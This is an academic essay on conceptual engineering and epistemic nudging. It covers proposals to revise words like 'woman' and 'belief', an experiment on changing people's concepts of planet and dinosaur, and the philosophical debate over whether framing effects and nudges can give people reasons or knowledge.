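The choice of verb also affected what people found plausible, even though the intended meaning was the same. In a preliminary study of sentences with "knows", participants found it more plausible that Jack knows what problems he had in the past than that Joe knows what problems he will have in the future, which is sensible, since the past is easier to know about. With "sees", the sentences about future problems seemed more plausible.

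But the participants were making quick judgments about isolated sentences, and they had no stake in Jack's problems. The experiments make it more credible that words like "innate" mislead people, but they don't show that removing a word would change anyone's settled beliefs.

### Changing what people notice

Other proposals are meant to direct attention. The best known is Sally Haslanger's, from 2000, which would revise the terms "man" and "woman". In slightly simplified form, Haslanger's definition counts someone as a woman if and only if:

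1. People regularly observe or imagine that the person has bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction.
2. The dominant ideas of the person's society mark people with these features as belonging in a subordinate social position.
3. This plays a part in the person's actually being subordinated in some respect.

Men are, correspondingly, people who are privileged because of features associated with a male's role in reproduction.

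Philosophers disagree about what Haslanger was proposing. In Burgess and colleagues' collection, Kevin Scharp distinguishes three readings. Haslanger may want to change the content of our concept of a woman, to use the word "woman" for a different concept, or to correct our beliefs about what the word has meant all along. Kitsik considers a reading in which the proposal is meant to make inequality more noticeable. Someone who had fully absorbed Haslanger's definition would think of subordination whenever they thought of a person as a woman, for example while reading a list of a company's directors. Haslanger does ask readers to understand themselves and others "as deeply molded by injustice".

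People who share Haslanger's aims dispute the proposal, as do people who don't. It implies that a woman who was not subordinated in any respect would not be a woman, and many people see this as a reason to keep the ordinary definition of a woman as an adult human female. Others would prefer the concept to emphasise gender identity. Supporters can reply that the revised terms pick out a pattern that is easy to overlook when using the ordinary ones. Experiments on accuracy could not settle the dispute, because two people can agree on every fact about the company's directors and still disagree about which facts deserve attention.

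Eric Schwitzgebel's proposal about the word "belief" is less politically charged. Suppose someone sincerely says that flying is safer than driving, but is terrified on every flight and drives whenever possible. Philosophers who equate belief with intellectual endorsement would say that this person believes flying is safer. Schwitzgebel would have philosophers use "belief" only when the matching feelings and behaviour are present too, and call the endorsement alone a "judgment". He argues that "belief" is a central word in philosophy and draws attention to whatever it names, so it should name the more important phenomenon. A philosopher who thought endorsement was more important could use the same argument to reserve the word for endorsement.

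Kitsik reads Andy Clark and David Chalmers's paper on "extended" belief in a similar way. They argued that a person's beliefs can include easily accessible information stored outside the head. If a forgetful man always looks up addresses in his notebook, treating the entries as beliefs makes it easier to explain why he sets off in the right direction.

### When an offer becomes an intervention

Haslanger, Clark and Chalmers published arguments and left readers free to disagree. Kitsik counts this as consulting people, because the engineer explains the proposed concept, its purpose and how it is supposed to work, and people can reject it. An engineer could go further and invite them to help design the concept. But some philosophers have described methods that give most people no such choice.

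Rachel Sterken, in Burgess and colleagues' collection, defends using a word as if it already had its revised meaning, even when the listener doesn't know the speaker is doing this. In one example, a father says he hopes his small daughter will grow up to be a strong and powerful woman. His friend, who has adopted Haslanger's definition of "woman", asks why he would want his child to be unjustly subordinated. In another, Amanda tells Beau that we need to get rid of women. She means we need to end the subordination of people perceived as female, but she knows Beau will understand something horrifying.

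Sterken thinks the confusion is useful because it makes people stop and think about what their words mean. It may also lead them to the new meaning, which could let them think things they couldn't think before. Sterken believes people do this all the time. For example, parents dressed babies in onesies that said "I love my mommies!", which presupposes that a child can have two mothers. The slogan may have helped other people get used to the idea.

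Sterken acknowledges that Amanda's listeners may form false beliefs and pass them on, and that they may misreport what she said. Amanda may even be lying, since she says something she knows is false in the ordinary sense of the words, and her plan seems to require that Beau believe it for a while. Sterken replies that Amanda intends Beau to understand her eventually, much as teachers tell pupils simplified falsehoods to prepare them for a difficult truth. Sterken also assumes that the speaker has good reason to think the project could succeed and won't seriously damage communication.

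The comparison with teaching is only partly convincing. A teacher knows there will be another lesson, but Beau may go home believing that Amanda hates women. If the method works, it is probably because Beau asks what she means and she explains. She is then arguing with him openly, which she could have done from the start, although Beau might have been less interested.

Mark Pinder and Christian Nimtz have described less confrontational ways to spread a concept. As Kitsik reports, Pinder suggests that an engineer publicise a new definition, persuade a high-profile group to defer to it, and then target influential people in other communities. This takes arguments and examples, but also "time, influence and luck". Nimtz suggests that convincing a few people may be enough if ordinary speakers look to them. The influential people have been consulted, since someone gave them reasons and they could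 have refused, but everyone else just picks up the new usage from them.

Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, explains why this could work. Thomasson sees words as human creations with functions and norms of use, so changing a word's meaning is like changing any other social norm. Drawing on work by Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, Thomasson says that a norm persists because people expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should too. An engineer therefore has to change these expectations, which they can do through public argument, official rules or trendsetters. Bicchieri and Mercier think that argument is usually the most effective, but that it is sometimes better to leave the argument implicit and let people discover an inconsistency in their views themselves, so that they don't feel manipulated. Someone who leaves an argument implicit for that reason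 is doing cognitive engineering even while using an argument.

Official rules change everyday concepts more successfully in some cases than in others. The DSM, the American psychiatric manual, defines depression in its own way, but people still also use "depressed" in the everyday sense. There was no competing everyday term for "bipolar disorder", which the manual introduced. The US Supreme Court's treatment of corporations as persons changed their legal standing but not what most people mean by "person", and Thomasson suggests that the change was too far from ordinary usage to spread.

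"Homophobia" spread much more successfully. Thomasson traces the word to the psychologist George Weinberg, who used it in 1969 for a heterosexual man's fear that others might think he was gay, and to Kenneth Smith, who used it in 1971 for an aversion to homosexuality. People could easily guess its meaning from its parts. Because "phobia" sounds medical, the word also suggested that the aversion was irrational and that it, not homosexuality, needed treatment. Thomasson thinks this helped to change attitudes and behaviour as well as language. That is plausible, but the word spread alongside a political movement and a change in psychiatric classification, so it's hard to say how much difference the word itself made. People might also object to such methods. Someone who disapproves of homosexuality on religious grounds could complain that calling this view homophobic treats it as a disorder instead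 of answering it, while supporters of the word could reply that it named a real prejudice.

In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber argue that trying to make it easy to get people to adopt new concepts goes against the idea of liberal democratic politics. They make an exception for settings such as professions that need to coordinate their concepts, where there can be good reasons for central control. Kitsik thinks the methods matter too, and finds a campaign against rape metaphors easier to justify than one that relies on institutional power to impose Haslanger's gender terms.

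### Revising PLANET and DINOSAUR

For now, the more pressing problem for conceptual engineers is getting people to use their concepts. Landes (2025), in *Conceptual engineering should be empirical*, observes that they have struggled to do this and argues that they need better evidence about what works. Landes and Reuter point out that successful changes, such as the distinction between sex and gender and the renaming of "gross stress reaction" as post-traumatic stress disorder, came from outside the field.

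Landes and Reuter tested whether they could change adults' concepts of planet and dinosaur. Astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet, because it has not cleared its orbit of debris. Palaeontologists count birds as dinosaurs, so dinosaurs are not extinct. Many people still think of Pluto as a planet and don't think of birds as dinosaurs.

To test this, Landes and Reuter used what they call a masked time-lagged design, in which participants are given an explanation and answer questions later, in what looks like an unrelated survey. People questioned straight after the explanation might answer from a memory that lasts only a few minutes, or guess which answers the researchers wanted.

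They recruited 730 people online and gave each person one of four explanations, a short one and a longer one for each concept. The short ones were about 200 words. The one on dinosaurs quoted *Scientific American* and said that birds are dinosaurs in the same way that bats are mammals that can fly. The one on planets quoted NASA and the BBC. The longer ones took two or three minutes to read and added pictures, such as emus next to bird-like dinosaurs, or Pluto next to similar objects beyond Neptune.

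The second survey opened a few hours later, from a different account and with a different look. The key question was the fourth of five, and the others were about things like chairs or Taylor Swift. Of the original participants, 560 took it, half of them within about five hours of the first survey. Landes and Reuter excluded 12 who guessed its purpose and compared the remaining 548 with 361 new people who had read no explanation.

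Each person did one of three tasks:

- **Completion.** They completed the sentence "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ...".
- **Feature listing.** They named three characteristics that came to mind when they thought about Pluto or dinosaurs.
- **Categorisation.** They said which of four things were planets or dinosaurs. One of the four was Pluto or a seagull.

Landes and Reuter counted the answers that conflicted with the experts' concepts, such as calling Pluto a planet or dinosaurs extinct. Answers that took no position, including those from people who thought the question was about Disney's dog, did not count as conflicting. The table compares people who had read either explanation with people who had read none. A larger χ² means stronger evidence of a difference, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

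| Task | Pluto | Dinosaurs |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | χ² = 8.67, p = 0.003 | χ² = 2.88, p = 0.089 |
| Feature listing | χ² = 8.05, p = 0.005 | χ² = 0.77, p = 0.38 |
| Categorisation | χ² = 33.48, p < 0.001 | χ² = 36.61, p < 0.001 |

Landes and Reuter conclude that they revised the concept of a planet but not that of a dinosaur. Readers of both explanations became much better at sorting. But the other two tasks better test what comes to mind by default, and on these only the people who read about Pluto clearly changed. About 20 percentage points fewer of them gave answers that conflicted with the experts' concept. If the participants were spread evenly, each of these comparisons involved only about 150 people, so the margin of error is roughly 15 points either way. The groups also came from separate surveys, and people were not randomly assigned to read an explanation or nothing.

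The longer explanation of why Pluto is not a planet had a significant effect on all three tasks, and the shorter one only on categorisation. Landes and Reuter found no significant difference when they compared the two explanations directly, so this is only weak evidence that pictures help.

The contrast between the concepts is also less clear than it looks, because the tasks were not quite parallel. "Pluto is ..." is about the object whose status the explanation had changed, while "Dinosaurs are ..." is about the whole category. Someone who had just learned that seagulls are dinosaurs might still think first of *Tyrannosaurus* and write "extinct". "Seagulls are ..." would have been a closer match to the Pluto task.

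### The follow-up study

Landes and Reuter proposed three explanations. Birds may seem too unlike typical dinosaurs for people to accept them as dinosaurs, it may be easier to shrink a concept than to expand it, or more people may already have heard about Pluto's reclassification. They asked 180 other people to rate how similar Pluto is to a typical planet, or an eagle to a typical dinosaur, from −3 to 3. They then asked whether Pluto is technically not a planet, or whether eagles are technically dinosaurs.

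| | Pluto | Eagles |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to a typical member | 0.45 | −1.17 |
| Agreed with the experts | 49% | 16% |
| Disagreed | 31% | 69% |
| Didn't know | 20% | 16% |
| Similarity according to those who agreed | −0.17 | 0.21 |
| Similarity according to those who disagreed | 1.41 | −1.64 |

The two average similarity ratings were one standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 1.0), which is a large difference. The gap between people who agreed with the experts and people who disagreed was similarly large for Pluto (d = 0.96) and larger for eagles (d = 1.35). These effect sizes describe how people see Pluto and eagles, not how well the explanations worked.

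The low rating for eagles may help explain why people resist counting birds as dinosaurs. But by the same reasoning, Pluto's similarity to a planet should have made it harder to exclude, as Landes and Reuter acknowledge. The figures better fit the idea that many people had already partly accepted the news about Pluto before the explanation convinced them. If that is right, changing a concept may take repeated exposure. The follow-up can't establish this, and it left open the question about shrinking and expanding concepts.

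It is also debatable whether the explanations changed people's concepts or only their beliefs. Someone can learn that birds are dinosaurs, just as they can learn that France borders Brazil, without changing what the word brings to mind. The good results for categorisation may show only that people learned the fact. That would be enough for an engineer who just wants people to believe that birds are dinosaurs.

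Landes and Reuter concealed the purpose of the second survey but did not use covert methods to change anyone's concepts. They chose scientific examples partly so they could give people openly sourced reasons and avoid what they call "sneaky tricks". The study therefore tests whether a few minutes of ordinary explanation can change a concept for a few hours, and leaves open whether trendsetters, social pressure or Sterken's deliberate confusion would work better or worse.

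### Why old concepts keep their hold

Even people who want to use a word in a new sense can't always do so. Fischer calls the ability to think in line with a new definition "conceptual control", and argues that people have it only in part. The main evidence comes from the experiments with "see". In the preliminary study, participants were confident that when "see" means "know", one can't normally infer that what a person sees is in front of them. But the inference still influenced how plausible people found the sentences.

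Fischer's explanation is that a familiar word brings its usual information to mind whatever the speaker means by it. This is harmless when the new sense only adds something. For example, "I saw the doctor yesterday" suggests an appointment, but you also literally saw the doctor. It causes trouble when listeners have to suppress part of the usual information and keep the rest. They tend not to suppress that part completely if the old sense is much more common than the new one and the parts usually go together. Telling them you are using the word in a special sense doesn't help, because this can strengthen a competing idea but can't remove part of the old one.

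Fischer thinks this has led even careful philosophers astray. In discussing Macbeth's hallucination of a dagger, A. J. Ayer distinguished the ordinary sense of "see" from a special one in which seeing a dagger just means having an experience like that of seeing one. In the special sense, Macbeth sees a dagger although nothing is there. But Ayer then argued that if Macbeth saw anything, it must have been something only he could access, a "sense-datum". On Fischer's reading, Ayer had slipped back into the ordinary sense, in which seeing a dagger requires something to be there. One can dispute this diagnosis of a single argument, but Machery attributes the same kind of mistake to biologists who talk about innateness.

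Research on learning supports the same conclusion. Landes and Reuter cite evidence that complex conceptual changes can take months or years, and that scientific concepts seem to suppress people's earlier concepts without replacing them. Their own participants may have ended up with both concepts, classifying a seagull as a dinosaur on a quiz while still associating "dinosaur" with something large and extinct. Tomatoes are a similar case, since they are fruits in botany but not in cooking.

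These limits help explain why conceptual engineers are drawn to changing the concepts of whole populations. A philosopher might accept Schwitzgebel's proposal about "belief" and use the word that way in seminars, but would hear and use it in the old way for the rest of the day. Kitsik concludes from Machery's and Fischer's work that an engineer may be unable to change how even a small, willing group thinks without changing the everyday concept, which requires changing how many other people talk. Few of those people will read the argument for the change, let alone accept it.

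But the same limits make it doubtful that such a campaign would work. If people who accept a new definition can't get rid of the old concept, a style guide is unlikely to remove it from people who have never heard the reasons for the change. Unlike an experiment, a campaign could last for years and change what people hear every day. However, *Engineering Social Concepts* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a widely held view that the features behind problematic social stereotypes track statistical patterns in people's surroundings, so these parts of a concept can't change unless the world does. On this view, replacing "secretary" with "administrative assistant" would not stop people from picturing a woman as long as most of the assistants they met were women.

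## Whether the resulting beliefs are reasonable and can be knowledge

An intervention can give people a true belief and still leave doubts about whether they are epistemically better off. Suppose a photograph in which a murderer looks unpleasant leads his supporters to accept that he is guilty. Their belief is true, but his looks are a bad reason for it, and it would be odd to say they now know he did it.

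### What counts as an improvement

Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij judge improvement by truth alone. Other writers add understanding and good intellectual habits, and Kitsik adds attention to what matters.

The same change can count as an improvement by one of these standards but not by another. Suppose a hospital manager reads a monthly report and correctly believes everything in it, including that the canteen lost money and that twelve patients fell on one ward. She thinks mostly about the canteen, which comes first in the report. An assistant knows that people dwell on what they read first, and moves the falls to the top without telling her. The manager learns nothing new, but she starts thinking about the falls. She is already better off in Kitsik's broad sense. If only truth counts, she is no better off yet, although she may go on to discover why patients are falling.

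Someone who cares only about truth could give more weight to true beliefs about important questions. Finding out why patients fall would then count for more than finding out why the canteen loses money. But the manager would still get no credit for a month spent worrying about the falls without discovering anything.

Kitsik points out that philosophers don't agree on how to use "epistemic", so the broad sense doesn't conflict with an established one. Allan Hazlett and Stewart Cohen think this lack of agreement is unfortunate, but Kitsik finds it convenient because it lets her discuss closely related interventions together. However, the broad sense also makes it easier for an engineer to claim an improvement that the target would dispute. Anyone can check how many patients fell, but whether the falls deserve more attention than the canteen is partly a question of values.

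The murderer's supporters present the opposite problem. They gain a true belief but understand the crime no better, and they may become more inclined to judge people by their looks. Whether they are better off depends partly on whether they are responding to reasons.

### Whether a frame gives a reason

Levy thinks nudges usually give people a reason to change their minds, contrary to the common complaint that they bypass reason. He says a frame such as "99 percent survive" works as an implicit recommendation. He says the same of defaults, so an employer who makes saving the default is implicitly recommending it. People can respond to such a reason quickly and without noticing it.

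One of Levy's examples is a study in which lung specialists read about a patient and decided whether the patient should have a CT scan. When the decision was entirely theirs, 54 percent ordered the scan. When they read that an emergency doctor had already ordered it, 71 percent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias because they thought only the clinical facts should have mattered. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs.

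Psychologists have tested whether wording conveys this kind of information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson reported in 2003 that people tend to call a cup "half full" if it was empty before and "half empty" if it was full before. They found a similar pattern when people described the results of a medical treatment in terms of survival or death. When a speaker called the cup half empty, listeners correctly inferred that it used to be full. In 2006 Shlomi Sher and McKenzie called this "information leakage". Two descriptions can be logically equivalent, meaning that one is true whenever the other is, and still convey different information, because a speaker's choice between them can reveal something else.

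McKenzie and two other colleagues found the same for defaults. People who thought others ought to donate their organs were more likely to choose a policy that made donation the default, and people who read about such a policy inferred that its makers favoured donation.

An invented example shows how much a patient could learn from a doctor's wording. Suppose doctors favour an operation in 90 percent of the cases where it is right and 30 percent of the cases where it is wrong. Those who favour it say "survive" 80 percent of the time, and those who don't say it 40 percent of the time. Then the chance of hearing "survive" is

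- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76 if the operation is right, and
- 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52 if it is wrong.

The likelihood ratio is 0.76 / 0.52, or about 1.5, so a patient who began at 50 percent should move to about 59 percent. An open recommendation would have a ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3 and should move the same patient to 75 percent. The wording therefore gives the patient a real reason, but a weaker one than an open recommendation would.

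The reason also depends on how other doctors talk. If every doctor learned about framing and always said "survive", patients could learn nothing from the wording about what their doctor thought. And a doctor who chooses the wording purely for its effect may mislead the patient. McKenzie and Nelson's results suggest that the patient might infer that survival is higher than usual for this kind of operation when it is only average.

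Levy takes the idea of implicit recommendations partly from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), Gigerenzer accepts nudging but objects to defending it by saying that people are irrational. He thinks this defence puts all the blame on individual minds and makes educating people look hopeless. If Levy and Gigerenzer are right about frames, being influenced by one is weaker evidence of irrationality than defenders of paternalism suppose.

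### Reasons and cues

Grundmann accepts that some nudges work as Levy describes. If Fox News reports that the stories about Barack Obama's foreign birth are false, its viewers have good reason to believe the report, because the channel would hardly say so without strong evidence. But Grundmann denies that most nudges are like this. People often stick with a default because changing it takes effort, even if the default is also a recommendation. In a later reply to critics, Grundmann adds that Levy must show that nudged people are actually responding to a reason, not just that they could be.

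Grundmann thinks nudges usually work through heuristics, which respond to cues rather than reasons. For example, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Ease of recall may be a useful cue, but Grundmann says one can't infer from it that the thing is common. Piedrahita and Vermaire reply that this sets the standard too high. People meet common things more often and so tend to remember them more easily. Ease of recall therefore makes it somewhat more likely that a thing is common, which is all that evidence needs to do. They seem right, since very little evidence guarantees its conclusion.

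A better argument from Grundmann is that nudges keep working even when people have information that should cancel their effect. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth. When the other people in the room gave an obviously wrong answer, participants agreed with them 37 percent of the time. Grundmann also mentions an experiment in which a picture of watching eyes made people more likely to pay for their coffee, although they knew that nobody was watching. Neither example settles whether nudges affect beliefs in this way, because people can repeat a wrong answer to avoid standing out, and they can pay for coffee without changing any of their beliefs.

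Suppose, though, that shoppers know a supermarket has shelved its products at random, so a product's position is not a recommendation. Grundmann expects them to keep a slight preference for products at eye level, because those are easier to reach. Researchers could run a similar test on beliefs by telling patients that a coin toss decided whether they would read about survival or death. If Levy is right, this should weaken the effect of the wording considerably.

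Levy accepts a test of this kind in *Response to Commentators*, a reply to critics of his book *Bad Beliefs*. He considers a proposal to tell people that a default was set at random. He is confident that this would reduce the default's influence, though perhaps not to zero, and predicts that people will be discerning. He also concedes that people sometimes draw attention to something in order to criticise it, so making something noticeable isn't always a way of recommending it.

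In the same reply, Levy defends the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable after hearing it repeatedly. A claim that many sources make is more likely to be true, and familiarity is a rough sign of how many sources have made it. This explains why trusting familiar claims more might be sensible in general, but it doesn't justify believing an advertisement more on the tenth viewing, when the only source is still the advertiser.

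The photographs of the murderer are harder for Levy to explain. He suggests that people who rely on their feelings are relying on a kind of testimony from themselves. Grundmann calls this a metaphor. The supporters' dislike of the man in the picture gives them no reason to think him a murderer if it is merely a feeling, and it can't be a reason for believing him guilty if it already includes that belief. Levy might say instead that whoever chose the pictures was implicitly testifying to the man's guilt. But in Grundmann's story the pictures come from the court, and the supporters have already rejected its explicit verdict, so it is hard to see why they would accept its implicit testimony.

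### Effects that are stronger than the reasons

Piedrahita and Vermaire define a nudge as having an effect out of proportion to the reasons it gives, which is a more useful way to frame the dispute. In the example above, the doctor's wording should move patients from 50 to 59 percent. If it moves them to 70 percent, the implicit recommendation justifies less than half of the change.

Levy holds that people typically respond to nudges in proportion to the reasons the nudges provide. Piedrahita and Vermaire argue that, if so, an implicit recommendation should work no better than an explicit one. But making organ donation the default has increased enrolment more than official appeals have, and making green energy the default can be far more effective than asking customers whether they want it. Grundmann makes the same argument about organ donation.

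This is good evidence about defaults but weak evidence about belief, because people can stay with a green energy contract just because they never get round to changing it, without thinking any better of green energy. To test Levy's claim about beliefs, researchers would need to compare a favourable frame with an open recommendation and ask people afterwards what they believed. They would also need to estimate how much each should have changed people's beliefs, and nobody has exact figures for that outside invented examples.

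Hurshman (2025), in the conference paper *Nudging as informing*, defends some nudges in medicine. Patients depend on doctors to identify and help them understand the important features of their situation. A doctor's wording, or the order in which the doctor presents the options, can direct patients' attention to things they ought to consider, and so support informed decisions. Unlike in Levy's defence, the doctor need not be recommending anything. A doctor might mention recovery time first because patients tend to forget about it.

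Hurshman's argument fits Kitsik's broad sense of improvement well, and it applies better to the order of options than to the choice between "99 percent survive" and "1 percent die". The patient learns the same risk from either wording, but "survive" draws attention to the chance of surviving, and the doctor would have to explain why that deserves more attention than the chance of dying.

Hurshman's paper describes nudges as influencing people without giving them a reason to choose an option, which Levy would dispute. *Nudging as Informing* (2026), an article in *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, defines nudging more neutrally as intentionally manipulating how a decision is presented to influence choices without removing options. This definition seems preferable when the dispute is about whether the presentation gives a reason, because it leaves that question open.

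### Whether Mia knows that John is guilty

Someone can have good evidence for a belief and yet hold it for a bad reason. Epistemologists say such a person has propositional justification, because the evidence supports what they believe, but lacks doxastic justification, because they don't believe it on the basis of that evidence. Most think knowledge requires both. A nudge doesn't destroy knowledge that someone would have had anyway, but it is harder to tell whether a belief can be knowledge when someone holds it only because of the nudge.

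Grundmann calls a nudge epistemic if it produces justified belief or knowledge, and argues that even a nudge that bypasses reasoning can do this. In his example, John, the charismatic leader of a party, has committed murder. The evidence against him is overwhelming, but loyalty and confirmation bias keep his supporters from accepting it. The court's public relations manager, here called Alicia, decides to counter these biases with another. She uses unflattering pictures of John and presents the trial in a way that makes him seem suspicious. Most party members, including one called Mia, come to believe that he is guilty. Mia has seen the evidence, but it isn't what convinces her. She answers the hard question of whether John is guilty by asking herself whether she likes him.

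Grundmann's argument that Mia knows John is guilty goes roughly as follows:

1. **Knowledge is safe belief.** A belief is safe if the method behind it produces only true beliefs, both in fact and in situations that could easily have arisen.
2. **A method can include things outside the believer's head.** Mia's method is not "responding to how a story is framed", which often leads to false beliefs, but something like "forming beliefs when Alicia steers her".
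3. **Alicia is a good guide.** She knows the truth about John, wants the party members to believe it, and steers them systematically and effectively.
4. **Mia's belief is therefore safe.** Alicia could not easily have led her to a false belief.
5. **Nothing else undermines the belief.** Mia has no good evidence that John is innocent or that she formed her belief unreliably.

It follows that Mia knows. For justified belief, Grundmann requires only a method that is generally reliable.

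The claim about methods needs the most defence, and Grundmann supports it with an example. Bertrand Russell comes downstairs at exactly 8:15 every morning and reads the time from a clock. The clock works on even days, but on odd days a demon stops it at 8:15 and restarts it later. Russell gets the time right every day, but Grundmann thinks he knows it only on even days. Since everything in Russell's head is the same, the difference must lie in the clock, so the clock must be part of his method. Grundmann admits that people disagree about this example, and that further argument is needed to show that Alicia belongs to Mia's method in the way that the clock belongs to Russell's. He therefore concludes only that epistemic nudging is possible if knowledge is safe belief and if we describe methods in the right way.

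Jonathan Matheson and Valerie Joly Chock object to both assumptions. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging: Reply to Grundmann* (2021), they point out that Mia's method fits many descriptions. It could be Alicia's nudging in general, her nudging of beliefs, her use of ugly pictures, or her use of them that week. Alicia may be reliable on some of these descriptions and not on others, and it's unclear which one should decide whether Mia knows. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that makes knowledge depend on reliable methods. Grundmann says he has no convincing solution but notes that other philosophers have proposed some.

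Matheson and Joly Chock also argue that, on Grundmann's assumptions, Mia could know that John was guilty without any evidence. They compare her to Laurence BonJour's character Norman, who is clairvoyant but doesn't know it. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable ability, but he has no idea where it came from, and most people say that it isn't justified. Grundmann replies that the belief should look to Norman like an unreliable hunch, which gives him a reason to distrust it. But the same reasoning seems to apply to Mia. If she asked herself why she had changed her mind about John, an honest answer would be that he looked horrible in the pictures. That should make her distrust the belief, and once it does, she no longer meets Grundmann's last condition.

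Another of Matheson and Joly Chock's objections seems weaker. Suppose Alicia's pictures persuade only Mia. Then Alicia is not effective, so on Grundmann's account Mia doesn't know, and it seems unfair that her knowledge depends on how other people reacted. Grundmann answers that other people's errors can matter, as when you read a stopped clock at a lucky moment and others read it at unlucky ones. He adds that one could assess the method separately for each person. A simpler answer is that a method can be safe without working often. If the pictures leave most party members unmoved, they have not given those members a false belief. The objection would be stronger if the pictures backfired and made some people surer of John's innocence.

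### Basing the belief on evidence

Matheson and Joly Chock think evidentialists have a better way to allow for epistemic nudges. Evidentialists hold that a belief is justified only if the believer's evidence supports it and the believer bases it on that evidence. Mia has good evidence, so the question is whether she bases her belief on it. Matheson and Joly Chock consider two accounts of what basing involves.

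On a doxastic account, you base a belief on evidence if you believe the evidence supports it, even if the evidence didn't cause the belief. If Alicia's pictures also led Mia to think the trial evidence proved John's guilt, her belief would be justified on this account. Grundmann rejects it because believing something for a reason means responding to that reason. You might think two arguments for a conclusion are good even though only one of them convinced you.

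On a causal account, the evidence must help cause the belief, but it need not be the only cause. If every influence on a belief had to be a good one, people would have very few justified beliefs. Matheson and Joly Chock suggest that the evidence might already have nearly convinced Mia, with only her loyalty holding her back. The pictures could then have completed the change, with the evidence still among the causes of her belief.

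Grundmann agrees that a nudge could work like this but denies that Alicia's does. The pictures would have convinced Mia even if she had never heard the evidence, so the evidence doesn't explain her belief. In other cases too, we can test whether a nudge has helped someone respond to evidence by asking whether it would have worked as well without the evidence.

Piedrahita and Vermaire think Mia doesn't know, and they offer a counterexample to both Grundmann's view and the doxastic account. In it, a racist juror believes a defendant is guilty only because the prosecutors have exploited her prejudice. The defendant is guilty, the evidence is strong, and these prosecutors appeal to racism only when the defendant is guilty. The prejudice also makes the juror think the evidence supports her verdict. Her belief comes from a reliable source, and she believes she has good evidence for it, but it seems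 clear that she doesn't know the defendant is guilty.

The prosecutors resemble Alicia in every respect that matters to Grundmann's argument, so anyone who thinks that Mia knows should say the same about the juror. This holds even if the case is persuasive mainly because racism is repugnant. It is easier to conclude that neither Mia nor the juror knows.

Piedrahita and Vermaire accept that justified beliefs can have some bad causes. Suppose you are too quick to blame thieves whenever you lose something, but then you watch security footage of someone picking your pocket. You know what happened, because the footage would have convinced you without the bias. They deny that the same defense works for someone whose evidence left them undecided until a bias tipped them into belief. Matheson and Joly Chock could reply that even this person's belief might be mostly due to the evidence. The evidence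 can contribute more or less to a belief, and nobody in the dispute says exactly how much is enough.

### Nudges that remove a distraction

A nudge can also lead to knowledge in a less controversial way. Piedrahita and Vermaire imagine that you have good evidence for something and would normally believe it on that basis. Ada introduces an irrelevant distraction that would stop you from believing it, but Zuzu removes it before it can mislead you. You then form the belief from your evidence, as you would have if neither had interfered. You were lucky that Zuzu was there, but you still have knowledge, just as you would still know the answer to a sum you worked out after narrowly avoiding a lack of oxygen.

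Zuzu has nudged you, because she has made you more likely to hold the belief without giving you any reason for it. Your reasons came from evidence you already had. Piedrahita and Vermaire call this an enabling nudge. An enabling nudge can remove anything that would lead an imperfect inquirer astray, not just distractions caused by other people. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, describes similar "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. Levy counts choosing a suitable news source for a correction as one of these, whereas Zuzu only removes a distraction.

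Alicia could have tried an enabling nudge. Suppose newspapers had printed their trial reports beside John's smiling campaign portrait, which kept reminding party members of their loyalty. Alicia could have persuaded the papers to leave it out. Anyone who then accepted John's guilt would have been convinced by the evidence. Unlike the ugly pictures, removing the portrait would have done little to convince people of his guilt if there had been no evidence against him.

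Accuracy prompts may be a real example, if Pennycook and colleagues are right that they help people use what they already know.

Enabling nudges still require someone to decide what counts as a distraction. Party members might say that John's portrait reminds them of decades of honest public service, which is some evidence about his character. Piedrahita and Vermaire also warn that removing distractions can be patronising and deprive people of chances to develop their own skills. They think enabling nudges are easier to justify than nudges that exploit people's irrationality, but they don't think enabling nudges are always permissible.

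### When a good reason comes in the wrong way

A doctor's statement that "99 percent survive" could work in any of these ways. One patient might take it as a competent doctor's recommendation and come to know that the operation is right, as people often learn things from testimony. Another might be too frightened by the word "die" to think about the figures, and the gentler wording would let them do so. A third might agree only because "survive" sounds pleasant. Neither the doctor nor the patient may be able to tell which has happened.

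Even the first patient, who received a good reason, could reasonably make the complaint Kitsik describes, because an open recommendation would have left the patient with more control over the decision.

Two critics, Rie Iizuka and Chie Kobayashi, argued that nudges must be transparent to respect people's autonomy. Levy replied that nudges are recommendations. He says it is often good to explain a recommendation, but this applies to all recommendations, and the context often makes an explanation unnecessary. For example, employees understand that a default savings rate is meant to balance their income now against their income in retirement.

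That may be true of a savings plan, where employees can see the default and usually know that someone chose it. A patient who hears "99 percent survive" may not realise that the doctor could have worded it differently, let alone that the doctor rejected the other wording because of how patients react to it. A patient can question an open recommendation and ask what the doctor thinks of the alternatives, but it is much harder to question a recommendation they haven't noticed, even if it is a good one.

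## What consulting people involves, and what can be done openly instead

Consultation comes in degrees, and telling people what you are doing is only one of them. For example, a doctor who says "99 percent survive" could add, "I put it that way because people find it less frightening." The patient could then question the wording, though the doctor wouldn't have asked the patient anything.

### Degrees of consultation

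Suppose a hospital finds that many patients refuse a safe and useful operation after hearing the chance of dying. It decides that its surgeons will mention only the chance of surviving. The hospital could involve patients in any of these ways:

- **Disclosure.** The surgeon tells patients about the policy and the reason for it, then follows it anyway.
- **A chance to opt out.** The surgeon uses the survival figure but tells patients they can ask for the risk in another form.
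- **Prior consent.** The surgeon explains that the wording affects how people react, asks which form the patient would like, and does as the patient says.
- **Approval afterwards.** The surgeon explains the policy once the patient has recovered and asks whether the patient minds.
- **Hypothetical consent.** The hospital asks nobody but has grounds for thinking that patients would agree if it did.
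- **A say through representatives.** A patients' council debates the policy and can change or reject it.

A chance to opt out helps only patients who understand the offer and are willing to speak up, and a frightened patient may not want to interrupt a surgeon. The offer also makes the survival figure the default, so a patient who keeps quiet may not have decided anything.

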